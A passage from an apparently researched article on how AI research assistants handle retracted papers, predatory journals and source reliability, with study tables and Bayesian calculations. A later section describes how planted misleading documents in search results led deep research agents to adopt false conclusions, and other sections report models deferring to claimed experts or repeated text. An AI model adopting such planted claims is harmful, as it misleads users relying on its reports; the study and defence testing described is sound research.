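| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three are specialised research tools, and none handled any paper correctly throughout. ChatGPT 5 did so for 8 of 15 papers (53%). In topic overviews, the tools recommended 13% to 53% of the retracted papers without a warning.

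These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 papers. ChatGPT 5's true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 75%, and the order of the tools in the middle of the table means little. Thirteen of the papers were medical. Most were also famous enough that the web has many warnings about them, so the tools might do worse on an ordinary retracted paper.

The scoring was strict as well. Answers that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong, although such an answer would put many readers on their guard. A tool also had to get all five requests right, which magnifies small failures. If it handled each request correctly 88% of the time, and independently of the others, it would get all five right for only

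$$0.88^5 \approx 53\%$$

of the papers, the same as ChatGPT 5.

The column of unflagged recommendations is more useful for someone who wants a literature overview. The gap between general chatbots (2 to 6 papers) and research tools (6 to 8) is smaller there. But a low number doesn't prove that a tool recognises retractions, because the tool may have failed to find the papers. Labenbacher and colleagues later added a comparison group of papers that had not been retracted. The tools found up to 90% of those, but they were newer versions than the ones tested earlier.

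They also tested OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for health professionals, and reported its results separately because it covered only some of the papers. It did well in topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted articles when asked.

### What models remember about retractions

Without a search, a model can rely only on what it learned in training. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. About 70% had simply been retracted or withdrawn. Others had a correction, a replacement or a published expression of concern. The model assessed the quality of each article 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. It rated 190 of the articles as world leading, internationally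 excellent or close to that.

The team did not ask directly about retractions, because an ordinary user would not. This makes the test realistic for someone who pastes an abstract into a chatbot, but less informative about an assistant that searches. Some of the papers may also have been retracted after the model's training data ended in October 2023.

The team then took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It agreed, at least cautiously, about two-thirds of the time. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that the model called a claim false in only 1% of cases. Agreement isn't always a mistake, since other studies may support a claim from a retracted paper. But the model endorsed at least one claim that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

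Thelwall's follow-up with three offline models, described earlier, used only articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models tended to recognise the same ones, which suggests they had learned about a few well-known cases. The detailed reasons they gave for retractions were usually wrong.

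False alarms were rare. When Thelwall gave the models titles and abstracts of ordinary articles from eight journals, they called only 28 of almost 49,000 retracted by mistake, or 0.057%. Averaged over the three models, the recognition rate was 15.1%. The likelihood ratio of the answer "retracted" was therefore about

$$\frac{0.151}{0.00057} \approx 260.$$

This seems to make the answer "retracted" very strong evidence, but the result does not hold for authors with a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, 50 of his intact papers, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged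 almost 18% of Boldt's intact ones. The likelihood ratio for Boldt's papers was therefore no more than about 3 (0.50 / 0.18).

The chatbots apparently associated Boldt's name with retractions and could not tell which papers had been retracted. They also wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the papers by other authors with the same name. When the team asked seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answered that a paper was "worth double-checking", which Metze considers useless in practice.

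The answer "not retracted" is nearly useless in both tests because the models also gave it for most of the retracted papers. They often justified it by noting that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction.

No published test appears to cover how the models of late 2026 handle retracted papers. Newer assistants search more often and may find more retraction notices, but nobody seems to have measured how many they still miss.

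### Why the warning gets lost

A retraction warning has to be in the assistant's sources, and then it has to reach the answer. Tay's two tests, which an earlier section mentioned for Scholar QA, show failures at both points. Each test used a single retracted paper from 2020, one well known and one obscure:

| Tool | Well-known retraction | Obscure retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Mentioned | Mentioned |
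| Ai2 Scholar QA | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Undermind | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Elicit | Mentioned | Paper not found |
| SciSpace | Not mentioned | Paper hard to find |
| scite assistant | Not mentioned | Paper not retrieved |
| Primo Research Assistant | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Undermind missed the famous retraction because its record of that paper was not marked as retracted, though its record of the obscure one was. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some research tools rely on their own databases and rarely update them from sources such as PubMed. Retraction information is easy to get. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free database, contained 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted.

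General deep research agents search the open web, so they can find news of a retraction even if the scholarly record lacks it. For the obscure paper, they found the post on Retraction Watch. This may also partly explain why general chatbots did better than research tools in Labenbacher and colleagues' test.

The ordinary scite search page marked the retracted papers correctly, but scite's assistant summarised the well-known one without a warning. The model that wrote the answer either did not receive the label or did not use it. Tay also noticed that SciSpace and scite's assistant hardly ever brought up the obscure paper, and suspects that they rank retracted papers lower. Scopus AI left out the well-known paper.

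An assistant may find an old, unmarked copy of a retracted paper, as SciSpace apparently did in the MSK librarians' test. Later papers also repeat retracted findings. In Gracia's sample, 53% of the retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. An AI reader confirmed 24 such citations by opening the citing papers, and found that none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted results. An assistant that looks for a second source could therefore find a recent, unretracted paper that repeats the withdrawn finding.

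**Uploaded PDFs.** Many people give an assistant a file they downloaded years ago. Tay uploaded a clean copy of the obscure paper to NotebookLM, ChatGPT with the o3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three summarised it without a warning. They did the same with a copy that had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. The stamp usually made a difference only when Tay asked whether the paper was retracted.

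### Famous papers and changing references

A report whose sources are all real, accurate and in good standing can still mislead if the selection is narrow. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, the GPT-4o study mentioned in the previous section, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave the model the titles, abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references. More than 60% of the suggestions that existed were among the most cited 1% of papers in their field and year, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

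Algaba and colleagues found that the suggestions were about as close in meaning to the paper as the authors' own references, so the preference did not come from suggesting irrelevant classics. GPT-4o also tended to suggest papers with short titles and few authors, and it suggested fewer of the authors' own earlier papers than they had cited. It probably reproduces famous papers more readily because they appear more often in its training data.

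Searching seems to weaken this preference. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put ten questions about research evaluation to Asta, 21% of the 262 references in the first round had more than 100 citations, but 11% had none. These are raw citation counts, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's percentages.

Asta's selection may also be skewed toward open-access papers, because it takes passages only from those and relies on abstracts for the rest. In the first round, it retrieved about 250 passages per question and only 11 abstracts. Its most frequent sources overall are arXiv and the open-access journals *PLoS ONE* and *Scientific Reports*. A good study behind a paywall is therefore less likely to appear in a report, or appears only through its abstract.

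Asta's selection of references can also change within days. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked the ten questions on 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November. The share of original references that reappeared ranged from 21 of 22 for the most stable question to 13 of 38 for the least stable. Asta assigned four of the questions to slightly different fields of study the second time, which may have altered the search, but references also changed for questions whose fields stayed the same.

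Several sets of papers can answer a question equally well, so references that change between runs aren't necessarily worse. But a user who asks once sees only one of the possible selections and can't reproduce it later. Tests that run each question only once are also less reliable, because a retracted paper may be missing from one report and appear in the next.

### No direct count of predatory journals

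No one appears to have published a count of how often assistants cite predatory journals. Florath's figures, such as 0.051% of classifiable references, describe what people cite in arXiv papers. Assistants might cite predatory journals less often than people do, because they tend to cite well-known work, or more often, because they search for text that is free to read, which these journals usually provide.

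Researchers could count how many of Asta's citations point to predatory venues, because Ai2 publishes a weekly list of the papers Asta cites. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa describe a version of the list with about 4 million citations from 113,000 queries. At the rate Florath found on arXiv, about 2,000 of those citations would point to predatory venues. The real number could be far higher, because medicine is the most common field in Asta's data but is rare on arXiv.

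## Do language models trust sources to the right degree?

A predatory-journal paper that appears in an assistant's search results does harm only if the model believes it too readily. Trust in a source is calibrated if it matches how often the source is right. A model with calibrated trust would rely more on a source that is right nine times in ten than on one that is right half the time, and it would ignore a source whose claims are no better than guesses.

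*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways trust can go wrong. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, for instance by mistaking a hijacked journal for the real one. Or it may judge the source correctly but fail to use that judgement in its answer. Better lists of journals would help with the first problem but not the second.

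### How far should a source move a model?

With a multiple-choice question, it is possible to calculate the right amount of trust. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks option B. The source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If B is correct, the source picks it with probability $r$. If C is correct, the source picks B with probability $(1-r)/3$. The likelihood ratio in favour of B is therefore

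$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

The model should multiply its odds for B by this ratio. Researchers usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that the source's effect becomes a shift that they can add:

$$\text{new log-odds of B} = \text{old log-odds of B} + \log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

For a model that first gave B a probability of 20%, the formula works out as follows:

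| Source is right | Likelihood ratio | Shift in log-odds | 20% should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 50% of the time | 3 | 1.10 | 43% |
| 90% of the time | 27 | 3.30 | 87% |

On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its answer should not change the model's confidence in any option. If the source does worse than chance, the model should become less confident in the answer the source gives.

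The formula assumes that the source's mistakes are random. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a more general version that allows for a source's typical errors. For example, a source might be right half the time and otherwise always repeat the same popular misconception. When it states that misconception, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the model learns nothing, whereas the table gives a ratio of 3 for a source with random errors. A single trust score for a journal would therefore be too high for some of its claims and too low for others.

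### Trusting a source that only guesses

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small open models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, with this benchmark in October 2026. They told each model that an independent predictor with a stated accuracy had picked a particular option. Each model answered 200 questions at least 200 times with the hint and at least 200 times without it, which allowed the researchers to measure the average shift:

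| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma's shift | Qwen's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved towards the predictor's option even when its stated accuracy was no better than chance. Without a hint, they chose that option about 49% of the time. With a chance-level hint, Gemma chose it 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. Solving the formula for $r$ shows that these shifts would have been justified if the predictor's accuracy were 62% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. At a stated accuracy of 95%, Qwen's shift is almost exactly right, but probably only because Qwen shifts a lot at every accuracy and the correct shift happens to be large there.

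The models could move away from an option. When told that a professor thought the answer was *not* B, Gemma lowered the log-odds of B by 1.5 and Qwen by 3.1. Yet a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them by 0.44 in both models. When Guo and colleagues also put hints into a mock retrieved passage, an explicit warning not to trust the passage reduced the shift toward the hinted answer by one or two log-odds units but left it well above zero.

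One possible cause is training that rewards a model for going along with users. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny artificial model in which only one of two sources carried information. After they rewarded it equally for following either source, it followed both. This shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that it did in Gemma or Qwen.

Models with two billion parameters or so are much smaller than those in most research assistants. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger ones on questions in English and four Indian languages. They looked at questions that a model had first answered correctly, then told it that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to that option:

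| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma took the source's stated accuracy into account. Qwen gave up about a quarter of its correct answers regardless of the stated accuracy, and GPT-5.4 rarely changed its answers. GPT-5.4 may have been right to keep them, because even a source with 90% accuracy should not overturn an answer that a model is nearly certain of. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how certain the models were.

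### Judging a source correctly and ignoring the judgement

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated the two failures with invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

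If the reports are otherwise equally good, the better record makes its source's answer seven times as likely as the other one. A model that had to choose should always side with that source, so swapping the records should change its choice by 100 percentage points. These are the results for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of the swap on its choice |
|---|---|---|
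| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B hardly used that judgment when they chose. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score suggests that developers can overcome the problem, at least when the prompt states each source's record.

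How the prompt presents the record also matters. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of the swap on an older model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points. The records did not affect the smaller Qwen3.5-9B with any of these prompts.

Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking an answer and using the result. Models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases on logic problems, and in up to 99.4% on scientific ones. They also adopted wrong answers more readily when they tended to make the same mistakes themselves. This could be a problem with papers written by chatbots, whose errors are likely to seem plausible to another language model.

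Real assistants rarely receive a source's track record, so they have to estimate its reliability themselves. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with Learn2Discern, a set of questions with numerical answers, such as Haiti's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984. Each of 13 models answered a question, was told that a named news site gave a particular figure, and answered again. Published reliability scores were available for all 132 sites.

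When two sites of different reliability made equally distorted claims about the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The size of the change correlated more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), although both correlations were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at resisting claims that led away from the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

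Both failures contributed to this result. In one version of the test, the models had to rate each site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so they misjudged many sites. The changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46, so they also made limited use of those ratings.

The models' behaviour is partly excusable given the study's design. Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned the figures to sites at random, and it is reasonable for a model to ignore the supposed publisher of a figure it can identify as absurd. A user's claim that a site published a figure is also hearsay, but the results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

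### Which cues persuade a model?

In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, claimed authority was the most persuasive cue. Models abandoned 41.1% of their correct answers when told that "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, compared with 12.5% when told that "most people who saw this question" had chosen it. The rate for the expert cue ranged from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma. Following an expert is often sensible, and accuracy rose from about 49% to 85% when the expert had supposedly chosen the right option. But the models had no evidence of the person's expertise beyond the prompt's claim, and a predatory journal can just as easily claim to have distinguished reviewers.

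Agreement among sources can persuade models more than the 12.5% suggests. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, so that the models could not rely on memory. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the same table of facts appeared twice, once under each of two social media users' names, every model favoured it over the government's version. When the table appeared only once, under both names, the models still preferred the government's version. Printing the table twice under a single user's name was almost as persuasive as using two names.

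The models in that experiment were therefore responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Ravikiran and Vohra mentioned the majority in a single sentence, which may explain why it had so little effect. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference.

Repetition could lead models to give too much weight to mass-produced papers, such as the six on oxidative balance and kidney disease. Some models do better if the prompt explains where each report came from. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, two speakers either passed on the same observation or each reported a separate one. GPT-5.4's choices differed by 75 percentage points between the two cases.

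Models also have preferences among academic venues. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of research papers with the same content but different journals or conferences attached. Many of the models' choices were sensible. They chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. They also preferred venues with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a venue's recent articles. Less sensibly, for papers about language processing, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

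Khan and colleagues took their venues from the top ten in each of five fields, so the experiment does not show how models treat predatory journals. The results do suggest a risk from hijacked journals, because the models tended to give similar trust to similar-looking names for a source, such as a newspaper's title and its web address. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit this. Telling the models to disregard the source mostly did not work.

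Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, models named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when the two conflicted.

How much models trust a source also depends on the subject of the claim. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read about two villagers who forecast river levels. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Five of the models also trusted the better forecaster more about the natural causes of other events, such as a fever, but hardly more about spiritual causes. In another experiment, Guan attributed meaningless New Age statements to a physicist or a spiritual leader. People find the physicist more credible, but most of the models preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary, still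 meaningless, most models switched to the physicist, so their judgement depended on whether the wording suited the speaker.

### Impossible statistics

The right wording also persuades models when the numbers are impossible. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the key tests, one source disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied the evidence it offered.

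A bare claim hardly moved the models. A plausible description of the method moved them most of the way from the consensus towards the dissenter, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of the additional effect of valid ones. In one example, a source reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. For a share of 75%, the interval should have been about

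$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2{,}400}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

wide, so the reported one was nearly 60 times too narrow.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, each model found the error at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the source anyway. One called the interval suspicious but still gave the source "significant weight".

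The models did discount irrelevant technical jargon. They seem to have noticed whether a method suited the question, but they did not use the numbers to check whether the result was possible.

Telling the models to verify the statistics often made them distrust valid statistics too, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. That description is too harsh for Claude Opus 4.5, because a checklist naming the exact errors reduced its reliance on impossible statistics more than on valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), its score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. However, the checklist was unrealistic because whoever wrote it had to know the errors in advance.

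### One misleading document in a long search

These experiments used short prompts, but a deep research agent has time to check one source against another. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether this protects the agent.

The researchers tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 research tasks, running each agent with three different language models. For each task, they chose one false conclusion and checked it by hand against authoritative sources. One of these conclusions recommended a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program. They prepared 5,933 documents supporting the false conclusions and added some of them to the agents' search results, without publishing anything on the web. A report counted as adopting a false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. A language model judged this and agreed with human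 annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

Without a misleading document, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. Adding more made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three documents, the number used in the other tests, and 58.3% for five. The 0% is unsurprising, since an agent is unlikely to arrive at such a specific falsehood by itself, but it shows that the documents caused the adoptions.

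The team then varied the documents' format, the apparent authority of the publisher, and the time at which the agent first encountered them:

| What varied | Condition | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Research paper | 61.0% |
| | Blog | 53.0% |
| | News article | 44.0% |
| | Social media post | 37.5% |
| Authority of the publisher | High | 61.0% |
| | Medium | 57.7% |
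| | Low | 46.2% |
| First exposure | Start of the research | 40.5% |
| | During the research | 44.2% |
| | Just before writing | 85.5% |

In all six combinations, papers were the most persuasive format and posts were the least. The publisher's authority had a smaller effect, and in two combinations a medium-authority publisher was slightly more persuasive than a high-authority one. Position in the search results hardly mattered, with adoption between 64.5% and 66.2% whether the documents came first, last or in between.

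Timing had the largest effect. An agent that finds a false claim early can still come across evidence against it, but has little opportunity to if it finds the claim in its last search. WebThinker adopted 27.7% of the conclusions in documents it found early, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. For documents found just before writing, the rates were 87.7% for WebThinker and 83.3% for DeerFlow.

A false conclusion can reach the report only if the agent retrieves a misleading document and accepts it. Zhu and colleagues measured these steps separately, using three paper-like documents from high-authority publishers. On average, the agents retrieved at least one of them in about 92% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in about 67% of those. The late documents always appeared in the search results, which helps explain why agents adopted their conclusions so often. But the adoption rate for late documents,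 85.5%, is well above 67%, so the agents must also have accepted them more readily.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five language models with web search had all classed as misleading when asked directly. The agents used three of those five models, yet they adopted conclusions from documents that their own models had identified as misleading in a separate check. Similarly, Pradhan and Goley's models overlooked an error in a group chat that they could find when shown it alone.

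### Gemini and the two defences

Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, also adopted false conclusions. It did so in 54% of reports when given three paper-like documents from high-authority publishers, compared with 41% for blogs, 34% for news articles and 28% for posts. Publisher authority affected Gemini more than it affected the open-source agents. The rate was 46% with medium-authority publishers and only 8% with low-authority ones. A single document was also less effective than three, at 27%. The comparison with the open-source agents is imperfect because the team could not alter Gemini's search results and supplied the documents as local sources instead. An agent might reasonably trust material from its user more than a page it found on the web.

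Without defences, DeerFlow adopted 60% to 76% of the false conclusions. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on it. The first was an instruction at the start to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it. The second was another agent, running on the same language model, that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it.

| Defence | Adoption across the three models |
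|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction at the start | 37–57% |
| Checking the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the three models. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both, compared with 57% and 58% with one, though a difference that small could be chance with only 100 tasks. The checking agent was seriously limited because it searched the same collection as the first agent, including its misleading documents, and could take them as confirmation. Keeping the checker's sources separate might avoid this.

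The team did not test whether the defences also made the agents reject true findings. Pradhan and Goley's results suggest the defences might, so a lower adoption rate could partly reflect general distrust.

### Would a real paper from a predatory journal persuade as well?

A paper in a predatory journal usually has the format that persuaded Zhu and colleagues' agents most, with an abstract, a methods section, precise figures and a reference list. Its authors may work at well-known universities, and the journal's name may sound like that of a learned society. Giving papers more weight than social media posts is reasonable because reviewers have usually checked a paper. A predatory journal publishes papers in the same format without that check, and a model cannot tell directly from the text that the review never happened.

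Papers that use jargon from the wrong field may be less persuasive, if Pradhan and Goley's results carry over. The greater danger is a competent-looking paper with a suitable method but bad data.

Real papers also differ from the documents in Zhu and colleagues' test, each of which supported a specific false answer to the agent's research task. A doubtful paper will rarely match a user's question so closely, and the assistant may also find better studies that contradict it. The 54.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often an assistant would repeat a false claim from a predatory journal.

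An agent may also be able to look up a real journal in DOAJ or on a list of predatory journals, whereas the publishers in the test were invented and appeared in neither. But a real paper can collect citations, which make it look more trustworthy than a document nobody has cited.

Finally, every document in the test was misleading, so an agent that rejected everything it read would have scored perfectly. In practice, many papers in predatory journals are probably sound. To measure calibrated trust, researchers would have to include true findings from poor journals and false ones from good journals, and count both true findings rejected and false ones accepted as mistakes.

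No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models trust predatory journals to the right degree. Khan and colleagues' method could be adapted by giving a model the same paper, once under a predatory journal's name and once under a respected journal's, and comparing how much each version changes the model's answer. This would show whether the venue affects the answer, but judging whether the answer changes by the right amount also requires an estimate of how much weight the paper deserves.

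## How much weight should a doubtful paper get?

Suppose a paper reports that a treatment works, but there are signs that nobody ran the study. Ignoring the paper wastes evidence if the study is real, but believing it is a mistake if it isn't. A simple probability model shows how far such a paper should shift a reader's opinion.

### One paper that may be worthless

The philosophers of science Bovens and Hartmann develop a model of this kind for measuring instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They assume that an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives positive readings at a fixed rate whatever the truth, and that the user doesn't know which. The same reasoning applies to a witness who may be inventing a story, or a paper that may come from a paper mill.

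For a paper, let $r$ be the probability that the study is real, meaning that somebody carried it out competently and reported it honestly. (In the previous section, $r$ was how often a source is right.) The model needs three other probabilities:

- $a$, the chance that a real study gives a positive result if the claim is true;
- $b$, the chance that a real study gives a positive result if the claim is false;
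- $q$, the chance that a worthless paper reports a positive result, which does not depend on whether the claim is true.

The likelihood ratio of a positive paper is then

$$\frac{ra + (1-r)q}{rb + (1-r)q}.$$

Take $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.05$, which are common targets when researchers plan a trial, and $q = 0.9$, because people who buy or invent a paper usually want a positive finding. The last column applies the ratio to a claim that the reader first thought 20% likely:

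| Probability that the study is real | Likelihood ratio | 20% should become |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 80% |
| 95% | 8.7 | 69% |
| 90% | 6.0 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 21% |

A 5% chance that a paper is worthless removes almost half of its weight as evidence. If the claim is false, a positive paper can come from a real study that got a false positive (0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%) or from a worthless one (0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%). The total chance of a positive result is therefore 9.25%, nearly double the 5% for a study known to be real.

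Doubt about whether a study took place reduces the weight of the most rigorous studies the most. A study with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a likelihood ratio of 800 if it were certainly real, but only 17.5 at $r = 0.95$. A large sample or a tiny p-value cannot make up for this doubt.

At $r = 0.5$, a negative paper counts against the claim by a factor of 3.5, while a positive one counts in its favour by a factor of only 1.8, because worthless papers seldom report finding no effect. This would not hold if someone had a motive to invent a negative result, as a company might if it wanted its product to look harmless.

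The formula assumes that whether the study is real is independent of whether the claim is true. An assistant can accidentally break this assumption if it gives a surprising claim a low starting probability and then also lowers $r$ because the result is surprising, which counts the surprise twice. The model also has only two kinds of paper, but many bad papers are partly informative, and for these $r$ is a rough summary.

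### Ten doubtful papers

Now suppose that ten papers all report a positive result, and each has a 50% chance of being real. If their reliability is independent, so that one being fake tells the reader nothing about the others, their likelihood ratios multiply:

$$1.79^{10} \approx 337.$$

This would raise a claim from 20% to almost 99%. But perhaps one mill produced all ten papers, or none of them. They are then all worthless or all real together, and the ratio becomes

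$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.05^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 1.3.$$

Ten such papers are weaker evidence than one alone, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Real studies sometimes fail to find a true effect, and with $a = 0.8$ all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. A mill would report ten successes 35% of the time, so ten successes in a row are evidence of a mill. If the claim started with a probability of 50%, the probability that the papers are real drops from 50% to 13%.

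The table compares different sets of papers, each with a 50% chance of being real:

| Papers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One positive paper | 1.8 |
| Ten positive papers, all independent | 337 |
| Ten positive papers from five independent sources, two from each | 18 |
| Ten positive papers from a single source | 1.3 |
| Eight positive and two negative papers from a single source | 2.6 |

Two failures make the set of ten from a single source more convincing, since a mill would rarely have sold them.

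Bovens and Hartmann derived the general condition for this odd effect. When one source reports positive results on two separate consequences of a hypothesis, the second report lowers confidence in the hypothesis if

$$(1-r)\,q\,(q - a - b) > r\,a\,b.$$

With these numbers, the left side is 0.0225 and the right side is 0.02, so even the second paper from the same source does slight harm. This happens when readers start with little trust in the source, worthless sources nearly always report success, and the tests are weak.

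They also show that independent sources are not always better. Suppose 10% of sources are real, and the rest are worthless and report a positive result only 10% of the time. Two positive reports from one source then have a ratio of 7.9, compared with 3.2 for one positive report from each of two sources, because a worthless source would seldom report two positive results. A paper mill is the opposite case, since its customers pay for positive results.

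An assistant should therefore group papers before it counts them. Shared authors, a shared dataset or near-identical templates all suggest that if one paper is unreliable, the others are too, as with the NHANES papers described earlier. A 2006 review of nausea treatments shows what can go wrong. It pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol and granisetron and found 36% more nausea with droperidol. Journals later retracted 16 of the 19. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues recalculated the result from the remaining three trials and found no clear difference between the drugs.

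### What the venue says about a paper

The model needs a value for $r$, and the journal is the easiest thing to look up. Papers in predatory journals look worse on average. A team led by David Moher examined 1,907 biomedical studies from presumed predatory journals and found that fewer than half reported ethics approval, according to *Dealing with predatory journal articles captured in systematic reviews* (Rice, Skidmore and Cobey, 2021). *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* describes a comparison by Bianchini and colleagues in which physiotherapy trials from journals on Beall's list scored significantly lower than other trials on a standard appraisal scale.

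In *The Quality of Statistical Reporting and Data Presentation in Predatory Dental Journals*, Nieminen and Uribe (2021) rated papers from 0 to 10 for how well they presented their statistics. The 50 papers from predatory journals averaged 2.5. The comparison group was 100 clinical trials, which have detailed reporting standards, so the type of paper may explain part of any gap in scores.

All of these studies measured how well authors described their work. An honest author may forget to name the ethics committee, and a fraudster can copy an ethics statement from another paper. None of the comparisons shows how often the results were true, which is what $r$ depends on.

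The venue could enter the calculation through $r$. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of papers in a field are real, and that worthless papers are five times as likely as real ones to appear in predatory journals. For a paper in such a journal, the odds of being real fall from 9:1 to 9:5, so $r$ is 64%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 6.0 to 2.4, which makes the paper much weaker evidence, but still some evidence. The factor of five is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured it.

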